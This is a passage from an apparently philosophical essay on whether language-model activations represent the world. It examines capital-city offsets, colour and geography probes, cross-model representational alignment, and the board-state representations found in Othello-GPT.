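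The same vector can lead to Beijing in one case and Warsaw in another because it changes the answer from a country to a capital, while the running vector determines which capital. Suppose, in a simplified example, that after "China" the running vector gives "China" a score of 10, "Beijing" 7 and "Warsaw" 3, while after "Poland" it gives "Poland" 10, "Warsaw" 7 and "Beijing" 3. Adding the vector lowers every country's score by 4 and raises every capital's by 2. "Beijing" then leads "China" by 9 to 6 in the first case, and "Warsaw" leads "Poland" by 9 to 6 in the second. If a country's running vector scores its own capital only slightly above other cities, another city can end up with the highest score, which may be what happened with Armenia.

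### Is the network sensitive to the relation?

On Shea's account, the offset between the state for a country and the state for its capital can represent something only if downstream processing is sensitive to it. The experiment supports the claim that it is, because adding the offset changes the output predictably. For upper case, Merullo and colleagues could also reverse the effect by subtracting the vector, which made the first letter lower case.

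This resembles the rat's planning, in which the cell for one place activates the cell for the next. In the language model, adding a fixed vector, the offset, to the state for "Poland" gives a state that produces "Warsaw". If the same offset links many countries to their capitals, and the network relies on it to answer, then the offset is a plausible vehicle for "is the capital of".

Williams speculates that the network works out the offset between "France" and "Paris" in the example and then applies it to "Poland". This would be a clearer case of sensitivity to a relation, since the network would be responding to the difference between two states. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this idea. They showed that a vector from one prompt can have a similar effect in another, which is compatible with the network having stored the vector during training. Williams also cautions that sensitivity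 to this offset wouldn't show sensitivity to other relations, such as overall distance in activation space.

There is good evidence that the network uses the mechanism to recall what it learned in training. When the prompt had already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" became the top prediction without "Poland" being the top prediction first. Merullo and colleagues also removed 24 feed-forward steps from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent when the model had to supply a capitalised word that wasn't in the prompt, but fell far less when it could copy the answer. If training kept the feed-forward steps because they supply words missing from the prompt, then on a historical theory supplying those words is at least part of their function.

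### Cities or words for cities

The offset might represent a relation between Poland and Warsaw, or one between the words "Poland" and "Warsaw", such as people's tendency to write "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these because it measures success by the rank of a word, and "Beijing" should rise in rank under either interpretation.

The other two tasks give some reason to think that the network's states represent words rather than what the words stand for. The offset from "silver" to "Silver" concerns only spelling, yet the network uses the same kind of addition for it, and the intervention worked more often than it did for capital cities. A vector for capitalising also worked less well when the model's vocabulary split the target into pieces, such as "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". Merullo and colleagues report that such splitting causes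 errors in the interventions generally. How a word divides into tokens does not depend on what it stands for, so this suggests that the states in these late layers are closely tied to the words the model is about to produce.

The running vector may still carry more than information about word forms. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that a language model's activation for "boat" combines information about boats with information about the word, such as its first letter. On this view, king-and-queen arithmetic works only within the part of the activation space that carries meaning. For surface tasks such as finding a word's first letter, a different part works much better than the whole activation.

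Even after meaning is separated from spelling in this way, the offset could represent either how people use words or what the words stand for. A part of the space that ignores spelling could still track use rather than what the words stand for, as word2vec's vectors do. Williams raises this possibility about structural correspondences in general. If the patterns in text match the facts about capitals, internal states that match the text will also match the facts, even if only the match with the text explains the model's success.

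If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, repeating the intervention wouldn't show whether the offset concerns cities or words, because the weights would be the same and the vector would still promote "Warsaw". GPT2-Medium learned only to predict text, which gives some reason to think that the offset concerns words. To defend the view that it concerns cities, someone would have to show that the model predicts text well because its offsets match geography, and not just because they match what people write about geography.

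## Colour and geography in language models, and likeness between models

The capital-city offset is a single relation that holds between many pairs of words. Resemblance accounts have a stronger case where a whole group of states matches a whole domain, as a rat's place cells match a maze. Researchers have found such matches for colours, places and dates in language models.

### Comparing two sets of distances

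A common way to look for such a match is representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008. The method compares the distances among the activations with the distances among the colours. It doesn't compare activations with colours directly, because a list of a thousand numbers has nothing obvious in common with a colour.

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the words "red", "orange", "yellow" and "blue" and measures how far apart the four activations are. People's judgements provide the distances between the colours themselves. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

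| Pair | Distance between the colours | Distance between the activations |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 30 | 0.2 |
| orange–yellow | 40 | 0.5 |
| red–yellow | 60 | 0.4 |
| red–blue | 90 | 0.8 |
| orange–blue | 100 | 0.9 |
| yellow–blue | 110 | 0.7 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order matters. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six pairs and ask which is further apart. The columns give the same answer 12 times and different answers three times. For example, red and yellow are further apart than orange and yellow as colours, but closer together as activations. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is

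τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons,

which here is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

τ measures structural correspondence in its graded form, and rotating the activation space leaves it unchanged. The method also involves no trained probe, which might learn the answer for itself. And because the researcher chooses distance as the relation in advance, a high τ across many items isn't guaranteed in the way that Newman's invented correspondences are.

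### Colour words and perceived colours

A model that learns only from text never sees a colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such models still arrange colour words to match how people perceive colours.

Abdou and colleagues took the distances between colours from CIELAB, a space whose three dimensions are lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The more different two colours look, the further apart they are in this space. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named 330 colour chips. Abdou and colleagues placed each colour word at the average position of the chips given that name, and kept the 18 most common words. They then gave the words to BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red".

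In their best layers, BERT reached a τ of 0.24 and ELECTRA 0.23. These values are modest but statistically significant, and no correlation was significant after Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' positions. Larger models also tended to match better, and the smallest version of BERT reached only 0.08.

In a second test, a probe predicted positions in CIELAB from the activations. The score, called selectivity, is the share of the variation in position that the probe explains, minus the share it explains when the colours have random positions. Abdou and colleagues also ran both tests on simpler sources of word vectors, including a table of PMI values and fastText, a method from the same family as word2vec.

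| Source of the vectors | Best τ | Best selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large pre-trained models capture the structure of colour markedly better than simple models. That seems fair for PMI, but fastText's τ is almost the same as BERT's. A method that learns only which words occur near each other can therefore capture much of the same structure.

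The match was also worse for colour words that tend to occur in fixed phrases, as "red" does in "Red Army", and better for those that often describe a noun directly. In preliminary tests, models trained on both images and text did about as well as text-only models. Abdou and colleagues also mention that people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colours are similar, which suggests that language carries a lot of this information.

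### Reading a map from a language model

The best-known study of places and dates is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark used existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, contrary to Williams's claim that they trained language models on a special dataset. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each. The only things they trained were linear probes, which predicted a latitude and longitude or a date from these activations.

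They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. The largest model, Llama-2-70B, produced these results on names that the probes had not seen in training:

| Dataset | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
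| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.75 |

More powerful, non-linear probes did hardly any better. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The low score for New York was unsurprising, because few people write about any particular school or bridge there.

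A probe can accurately predict where places are even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate feature for each country, such as "is in France" and "is in Japan", without anything that relates one country's position to another's. A probe could then learn France's latitude and longitude from its own training data and assign them to every French place.

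To check this, they left out one country at a time when training the probes, then tested the probes on places in that country. The error for each place was the fraction of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position.

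That pattern is encouraging for a resemblance account, which requires the activations to preserve relations among places, not to contain latitudes. A map without a grid still shows that Portugal is west of Spain. But Gurnee and Tegmark treat the result as weak evidence, because the model could have features for regions that cross borders. A feature for Scandinavia, for example, would help a probe trained on Sweden to place Norway. Within New York City, leaving a borough out of training raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, close to the error expected from guessing.

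### Changing where a model places a city

Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. They searched for individual neurons that respond to place or time and ran some basic interventions on them. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) focused on interventions in *More than Correlation*, using two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

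Chen and colleagues began with representational similarity analysis and found only a weak match. The average τ between distances on the globe and distances among activations for countries was about 0.2, and only 5 of 20 countries had a significant individual τ. Probes did better, and non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, unlike in Gurnee and Tegmark's models. They also trained some probes to minimise distance on the surface of a sphere, because an ordinary measure of error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line.

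The intervention uses the probe to decide how to change an activation. Suppose the probe's estimate from the model's activation for Tokyo is 30° north and 135° east, when the city is at about 36° north and 140° east. Chen and colleagues calculate how a small change to each number in the activation would affect the probe's error. They then change the activation in the direction that reduces the error, or in the opposite direction to increase it, and run the later layers as usual.

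Moving activations towards the true coordinates made the models better at naming a city's country, and moving them away made the models worse at it. The accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted the country from the last layer changed in the same way. Williams notes that the harm was large and the improvement much smaller, though both were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already performing close to their best.

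The harm alone would prove little, because a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a network's output. The improvement is better evidence that the later layers use something the probe reads, but that may not be location. If the probe relies partly on features for countries, then pushing Tokyo's activation towards the right coordinates also pushes it towards "is in Japan", which alone would help the model name the country. A question about which of two Japanese cities is further north would be a better test, since knowing the country wouldn't help.

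Shea requires that downstream processing respond to the relation between states for a correspondence to count as exploited. A question comparing distances between cities would come closer to testing this. A model needs only the activation for Tokyo to identify its country, but to work out whether Kyoto or Sapporo is nearer to Osaka, it would have to relate the activations for several cities, unless it had memorised the answer.

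### The same shapes from word counts

Texts about neighbouring places mention many of the same rivers, roads and politicians. A model that tracked only which words occur together might therefore place neighbouring cities close together. Its match with the world would then be a side effect of its match with word statistics. The fastText results suggest this could be true of colour, and more recent mathematical work shows how it could happen for dates and places.

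Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and why probes can read the coordinates of cities. They start from the assumption that how strongly two words of one kind are associated depends only on how far apart the things they name are:

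P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance from i to j).

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are the words' overall frequencies, and C is a function that decreases with distance. For months, distance means the time between them, so "January" is as strongly associated with "February" as "June" is with "July". Karkada and colleagues found that this fits the counts in Wikipedia well.

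Methods like word2vec learn vectors whose products match PMI, so vectors for the months need products that depend only on the time between the months. Points on a circle have this property. If each month is 30 degrees further round than the last, the product of two months' vectors is

cos(30° × number of months between them).

The product is 0.87 for January and February, 0 for January and April, and −1 for January and July. It is also 0.87 for December and January, which are neighbours on the circle. Real word counts don't follow this curve exactly, so the vectors also contain smaller, faster waves, which appear as ripples when researchers plot the vectors in more dimensions.

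Years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. For places, the largest components of the vectors vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can easily recover the coordinates. The theory also predicts that using four times as many components cuts the probe's squared error to about a quarter for a line, such as a series of years, but only to about half for a map. Karkada and colleagues tested this prediction on word vectors from Wikipedia.

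Their proofs apply only to word-vector models, but they found similar shapes inside large language models. Unlike word-vector models, language models can use context. For example, "May" is also a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the activations for the months form a more circular shape from layer to layer.

Karkada and colleagues then set the co-occurrence statistics between months to zero. The months still formed a circle in vectors of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, because many other words are seasonal. "December" and "January" occur near "ski", while "August" occurs near "beach", and vectors with so few dimensions relative to the vocabulary can capture only broad patterns such as the seasons. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover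 it.

This theory covers concepts that vary continuously. Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchies, in which one category contains others, remained unexplained. As its title indicates, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also traces that geometry to how often words occur together.

Deriving the geometry from word counts shows that a model could acquire it with no contact with the world except through text. It doesn't follow that the model's states represent word counts. A biologist could predict the frog's state from the light on its retina without settling whether the state represents the light or the fly. In Karkada and colleagues' own model, "ski" and "December" occur together because both depend on the time of year. The seasons shape the text, which shapes the vectors. Karkada and colleagues say that language models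 develop a form of "perceptual grounding" from text alone.

The derivation does undermine the argument that a model must represent the world because its activations are arranged like the world. Word2vec's vectors have much the same arrangement, but its success in training depends only on which words occur together.

There is some evidence that language models use the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which models rely on circular structure to add, for example to work out which month is five months after November. Moving five steps of 30 degrees round the circle from November leads to April. If models do this, the order of the months helps explain their success, including on sums that their training text doesn't contain. But the calendar is a human convention, so the contrast between the facts and what people say is less sharp for months than for cities.

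### Tightening one match at a time

Williams's proposed experiment could test the two explanations against each other by separately strengthening a layer's match with the world and its match with word statistics. For geography, this requires places that are close on the map but mentioned together less often than places farther apart. Windsor, Canada, is just across a river from Detroit, but people probably mention it more often with Toronto, which is over 300 kilometres away. Moving the activations for Windsor and Detroit closer together would improve the layer's match with the map, while moving those for Windsor and Toronto closer together would improve its match with word statistics. The researchers would make both kinds of change for many cities and compare the results.

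Chen and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment. They strengthened and weakened the match with real geography but, as Williams points out, they didn't do the same for word statistics, so the two effects can't be compared. They also counted an answer as correct if it was true, whereas Williams would judge these purely predictive models by how much probability they gave to what people actually write.

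Word statistics would not necessarily match better than geography on this measure, because the result depends on which statistics the researchers use. If they use only how often two names occur near each other, geography could match better. A model that located Windsor correctly could predict the next word of "the drive from Windsor to Detroit takes ten", even if the two names rarely occur together. But if the statistics include every pattern in the text, they also include what people write about distances. The match with the text would then be nearly the same as the match with the map, and the experiment could not separate them. A result in favour of geography would therefore rule out only the word statistics the researchers tested.

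### Likeness between models

The same approach can compare one network with another instead of with the world. Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), argued that networks are becoming more alike as they improve, even when their designs or kinds of training data differ. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their claim that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Their hypothesis is named after Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows that real things cast on the wall of a cave. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover the things that cast them.

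The evidence comes from kernel alignment. A kernel here is a table of how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs. Researchers give two models the same inputs, or matching ones such as photographs and their captions, and compare the two tables. The models are aligned if two captions produce similar activations in the language model whenever the matching photographs produce similar activations in the vision model.

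One version of the measure compares only nearest neighbours. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 captioned photographs and, for each one, lists the ten most similar photographs according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. If four items are on both lists, the overlap is 0.4, whereas two random lists would overlap by about 0.01 on average. Landau and Keren report that, in Huh and colleagues' tests, alignment increased with model size and performance on standard benchmarks, including alignment between text models and image models.

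Large models can also look alike by chance. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two large networks with random activations would therefore produce almost the same table of similarities, in which each input is similar only to itself. These networks would score high on some measures of alignment, although neither has learned anything.

Landau and Keren say that Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), proved that accidental correlations become more common as models grow, and found that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this. According to Shi, Han and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth in centered kernel alignment, a measure that uses the whole table of similarities, but nearest-neighbour overlap still increased with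 model size.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Two models may both place a photograph of a poodle closest to photographs of other dogs, while one places dogs in general closer to horses and the other places them closer to sofas. According to Shi and colleagues, the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis was nearest-neighbour overlap, so the correction didn't remove it. They argue that this evidence was always too weak, because nearest-neighbour overlap is one of the least demanding kinds of alignment and the hypothesis requires the most demanding kind.

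### Alignment and content

Landau and Keren object that even perfect alignment wouldn't show what the models represent. Two networks whose detectors both fire for dogs and badly lit horses could be perfectly aligned, but the disjunction problem would remain for each, and adding more networks that respond the same way wouldn't solve it.

Landau and Keren think the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To show that these structures represent reality, researchers would also have to identify the states that carry content and explain how later processing uses them to succeed at particular tasks. Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to assess what a model represents without specifying a task, as alignment studies usually do.

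*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* raises a different objection, that it is unclear what the models are supposed to be converging on. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality in terms of a probability distribution over events. But a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it in the way they converge on each other. A model's knowledge of the distribution would be a representation, but Huh and colleagues don't say what form that knowledge takes.

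*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of why models align. In biology, an organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers but not the colour red. The paper proposes that a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. On this account, two systems align to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, whether or not there is a single best way to represent the world.

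The two hypotheses explain differences between systems in different ways. If every good system approaches the same ideal, the remaining differences should be errors or noise. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences are systematic. For example, vision networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. A network trained to distinguish breeds of dog picks out different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal that a solid object is in the way.

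The evidence from Bosch and colleagues counts against treating all differences as noise. It is weaker evidence against the claim that differences will shrink as models grow, because it comes from existing animals and networks. They reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience still wouldn't have human representations, because it would still have a bee's senses and needs. This is plausible for bees, but the largest AI models increasingly learn from the same mixture of text and images, so their constraints may also become more alike, in which case both hypotheses would predict more alignment.

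Two language models trained on much of the same web text may both place Windsor near Toronto because they learned from the same sentences. Alignment between a language model and a vision model is harder to explain this way, because the vision model may never have processed a sentence. It suggests that patterns in text match patterns in photographs, presumably because people write about the things that cameras record. But the word-statistics explanation already depends on a match between words and the world, so the alignment doesn't settle whether the language model's states represent words or the world.

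## The board state in a network trained on Othello moves

Maps and colour spaces in language models are hard to interpret because nobody can list everything that text conveys about cities or colours. The board game Othello is simple enough to describe completely. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs of their colour on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, but anyone who knows the rules can use it to work out the state of the board after each move.

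### Learning from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and its 60 tokens represent the squares where a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs have colours.

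One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-games network, 5.17 per cent for the championship network, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

The first network's task is unusually clear because the games it learns from are played at random. In a position with ten legal moves, each is equally likely to come next, so the lowest possible average loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. The network reaches it only by giving each legal move a probability of 10 per cent. Predicting the next token is therefore the same task as identifying the legal moves, whereas predicting text about capitals can differ from naming the capitals correctly.

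Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On ordinary games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, which rules out the explanation that the network had memorised whole sequences. Yetman says that many of the possible boards never appeared in this network's training. But Li and colleagues point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of those boards may have appeared.

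### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations in one layer. The lowest error rates in any layer were as follows:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A two-layer probe can do some of the computing itself. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, so training must have made the board state much easier to recover.

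To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for a single square switched, for example from white to black, and repeated the change in the later layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the board with that square changed. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so one wrong move counted as two errors.

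The edited network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the new board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Edits that produced boards no legal game could reach worked at least as well, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit. The later layers apparently apply the rules of Othello even to combinations of discs that never came up in training.

### "Mine" and "yours"

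The linear probes did badly because the discs were labelled by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the random-games network again, but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, report almost the same figures. They consider the new labels more natural because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

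A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × p is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the activations contain m and p as separate directions. A linear probe for colour then computes

am + bp + c,

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs occur when m and p are both 1 or both −1. The probe's outputs in these two cases add up to 2c, so c has to be positive. White discs occur when m and p differ, and the outputs in those two cases also add up to 2c, so c has to be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, but a two-layer probe can.

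A linear probe can still identify the empty squares, about 53 per cent of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to what the black-and-white linear probes achieved.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

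### What the two theories say about the labels

Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. A researcher could call the neuron a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

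Teleosemantics gives a less subjective answer for Othello. Suppose C4 holds a white disc and white is about to move, so the feature for C4 indicates "mine". White plays elsewhere, and on black's turn the feature indicates "yours", although the disc is still white. If the feature's "mine" direction represented white, it would be right on white's turns and wrong on black's, yet the network would predict legal moves equally well on both. A theory like Millikan's therefore favours "mine", because the later layers need information about whether the disc belongs to the player about to move.

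A theory like Neander's gives the same answer because the feature responds to ownership, not colour. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to one player's moves, and whose turn it is determines which player. The two theories disagreed about the frog because its eyes respond to a different property from the one its stomach needs. In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers track the same property that the later layers need.

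Structural correspondence alone doesn't determine whether the discs should be labelled by colour or by owner. On any single board, discs of the same colour also have the same owner, so both labellings preserve the relation "belongs to the same player as". Shea's requirement that later processing exploit the correspondence helps to decide between them. Adding the "mine" direction has the same kind of effect on either player's turn, so the later layers respond to ownership relative to the player about to move.

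Both theories can therefore support "mine" over "black" as what the feature represents, but it is harder for either to rule out that the feature represents a property of the list of moves. The moves and the rules together determine the board, so any claim about the board, such as "the disc on C4 is mine", is true exactly when the list has a certain complicated property. The random games involved no physical board, and the board state can't change while the list of moves stays the same, whereas Poland's capital could change without any change in text about Poland.

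The edits corresponding to unreachable boards give some reason to think the features represent the board rather than the moves played. No legal sequence of moves leads to such a board, but the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on it. This isn't conclusive, because each square's feature could still represent a fact about the moves played, even if no sequence could make all 64 facts true at once. However, the features' effects on the predictions are much simpler to explain if the features represent the board.

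### When the decoded board is wrong

If the features represent the board, some illegal predictions should result from the network misrepresenting it. Li and colleagues showed that this can happen by changing the feature for a square without changing the moves. The network then misrepresented that square and predicted moves that were legal only on the edited board. Harding's "correct" intervention does the reverse, repairing an error that the network made by itself.

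Errors that occur without editing are less closely tied to illegal moves. The best linear probe gets 0.4 per cent of squares wrong, so at least 0.4 per cent of boards contain an error, even if those boards are wrong in every square. This minimum is 40 times the rate of illegal top predictions, so at most about one in 40 boards with an error can lead to an illegal top prediction.

This may be because the probe made the error rather than the network, because a top prediction can be legal even when the network has a distant square wrong, or because the network does not always need the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probe read the whole board correctly and the earliest at which all the top predictions were legal. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board was correct, and this was more common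 towards the end of the game. The board features still mattered, since editing them after move 30 left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit.

The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises too, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the network's top prediction very rarely being illegal, because many illegal moves can share that small probability. The two trends fit the idea that board errors cause illegal moves, but both could occur just because long games are difficult.

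A direct test would start from positions where the top prediction is illegal and ask whether the move would be legal on the board the probe reads. Three kinds of illegal move that Cao and colleagues distinguish would make the test more precise:

- A move to an occupied square suggests that the network wrongly has the square as empty.
- A move that traps no discs suggests an error about who owns a disc nearby.
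- A move that would be legal for the opponent suggests that the network has "mine" and "yours" the wrong way round.

Researchers could then correct the relevant feature and see whether the illegal move became less probable. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish these kinds of move from legal ones and from each other, but they didn't intervene on the activations. Illegal top predictions are rare but not too rare to study. Li and colleagues set aside about 3.8 million random games for validation, and at an error rate of 0.01 per cent the network would make roughly 20,000 illegal top predictions on them.

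### Many local rules

Reading an accurate board out of the network doesn't show how the network computes it. A person would normally update the board after each move, but the network can't do this step by step because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* that the network combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board.

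One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. The network then shifts its features for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the others, but when it is wrong, later layers correct the features.

Other rules identify legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as an empty square next to a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each matched a group of these patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 boards. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they promoted by about 1.5 per cent on average and had almost no effect on other moves.

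In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, counting from zero.

They then removed the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern. For 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the legal move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8 per cent when a different pattern did. The neurons are fairly specific to their pattern, but the network can usually predict the move without them, so it must have other ways of doing so.

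Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. One commenter on their post adds that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, once compiled, also performs a long series of local checks. A parallel system that ran them all at once could look like a collection of unrelated rules even if the checks formed one algorithm.

A network that uses local rules can still represent a board. The rules take features for squares as input and change either those features or the predictions. On a teleosemantic theory, the features can have the function of tracking discs however the network computes those features, just as a frog's eye can track flies by a crude method.

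The rules matter more to a resemblance theorist, because the network may not arrange its squares as a map would. Othello-GPT seems to have a separate feature for each square, and the weights of its pattern neurons determine which squares lie in a line. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for each square and found that they roughly formed a grid. But the untrained network also produced a jumbled grid, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether later layers use this arrangement. The pattern neurons respond to combinations of features that match combinations of discs. This correspondence is real and the network uses it, but it is less like a map than a plot of the board would suggest.

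### One board, two histories

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise a different doubt, that legal predictions are weak evidence of a coherent model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A network that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

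They propose two stricter tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first, compression, is whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second, distinction, is whether it correctly identifies how the allowed continuations differ after sequences that lead to different states. They also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones, which they call "detours", and checked whether it could finish the game legally.

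| Test | Random-games network | Championship network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction (recall) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The random-games network, the one Nanda and colleagues probed, passes almost perfectly. The doubt therefore applies to the championship network, though a two-layer probe could still read the board from it with an error of 9.4 per cent.

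The compression score of zero is weaker evidence against the network representing the board than it seems. For each pair of openings leading to the same board, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of one opening and counted the pair as a failure if the network gave any move in them a probability below 1 per cent after the other opening. A network that predicts experts' moves might reasonably treat the same board differently after different openings, because the opening may indicate how the players think. The result with detours is harder to explain this way, because the network then made illegal moves.

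These tests bear on structural correspondence. A homomorphism lets several internal states stand for the same board, as long as they preserve its relations to other boards. If two states for one board lead to different sets of legal moves, they don't preserve those relations. A probe can still score well in that case, because it checks the squares one position at a time.

Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a possible turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time. But its compression score was 0.10, and random detours at 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. A network trained on random journeys had a compression score of 0.50, and its routes stayed valid much more often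 when detours were added.

### What counts as a world model

Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look inside it instead, because a table listing the right response to every position could behave perfectly without containing a model. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

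g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In Othello, w is the state of the game, α produces the list of moves, and φ(w) is the board. They expect real networks to satisfy the equation only approximately.
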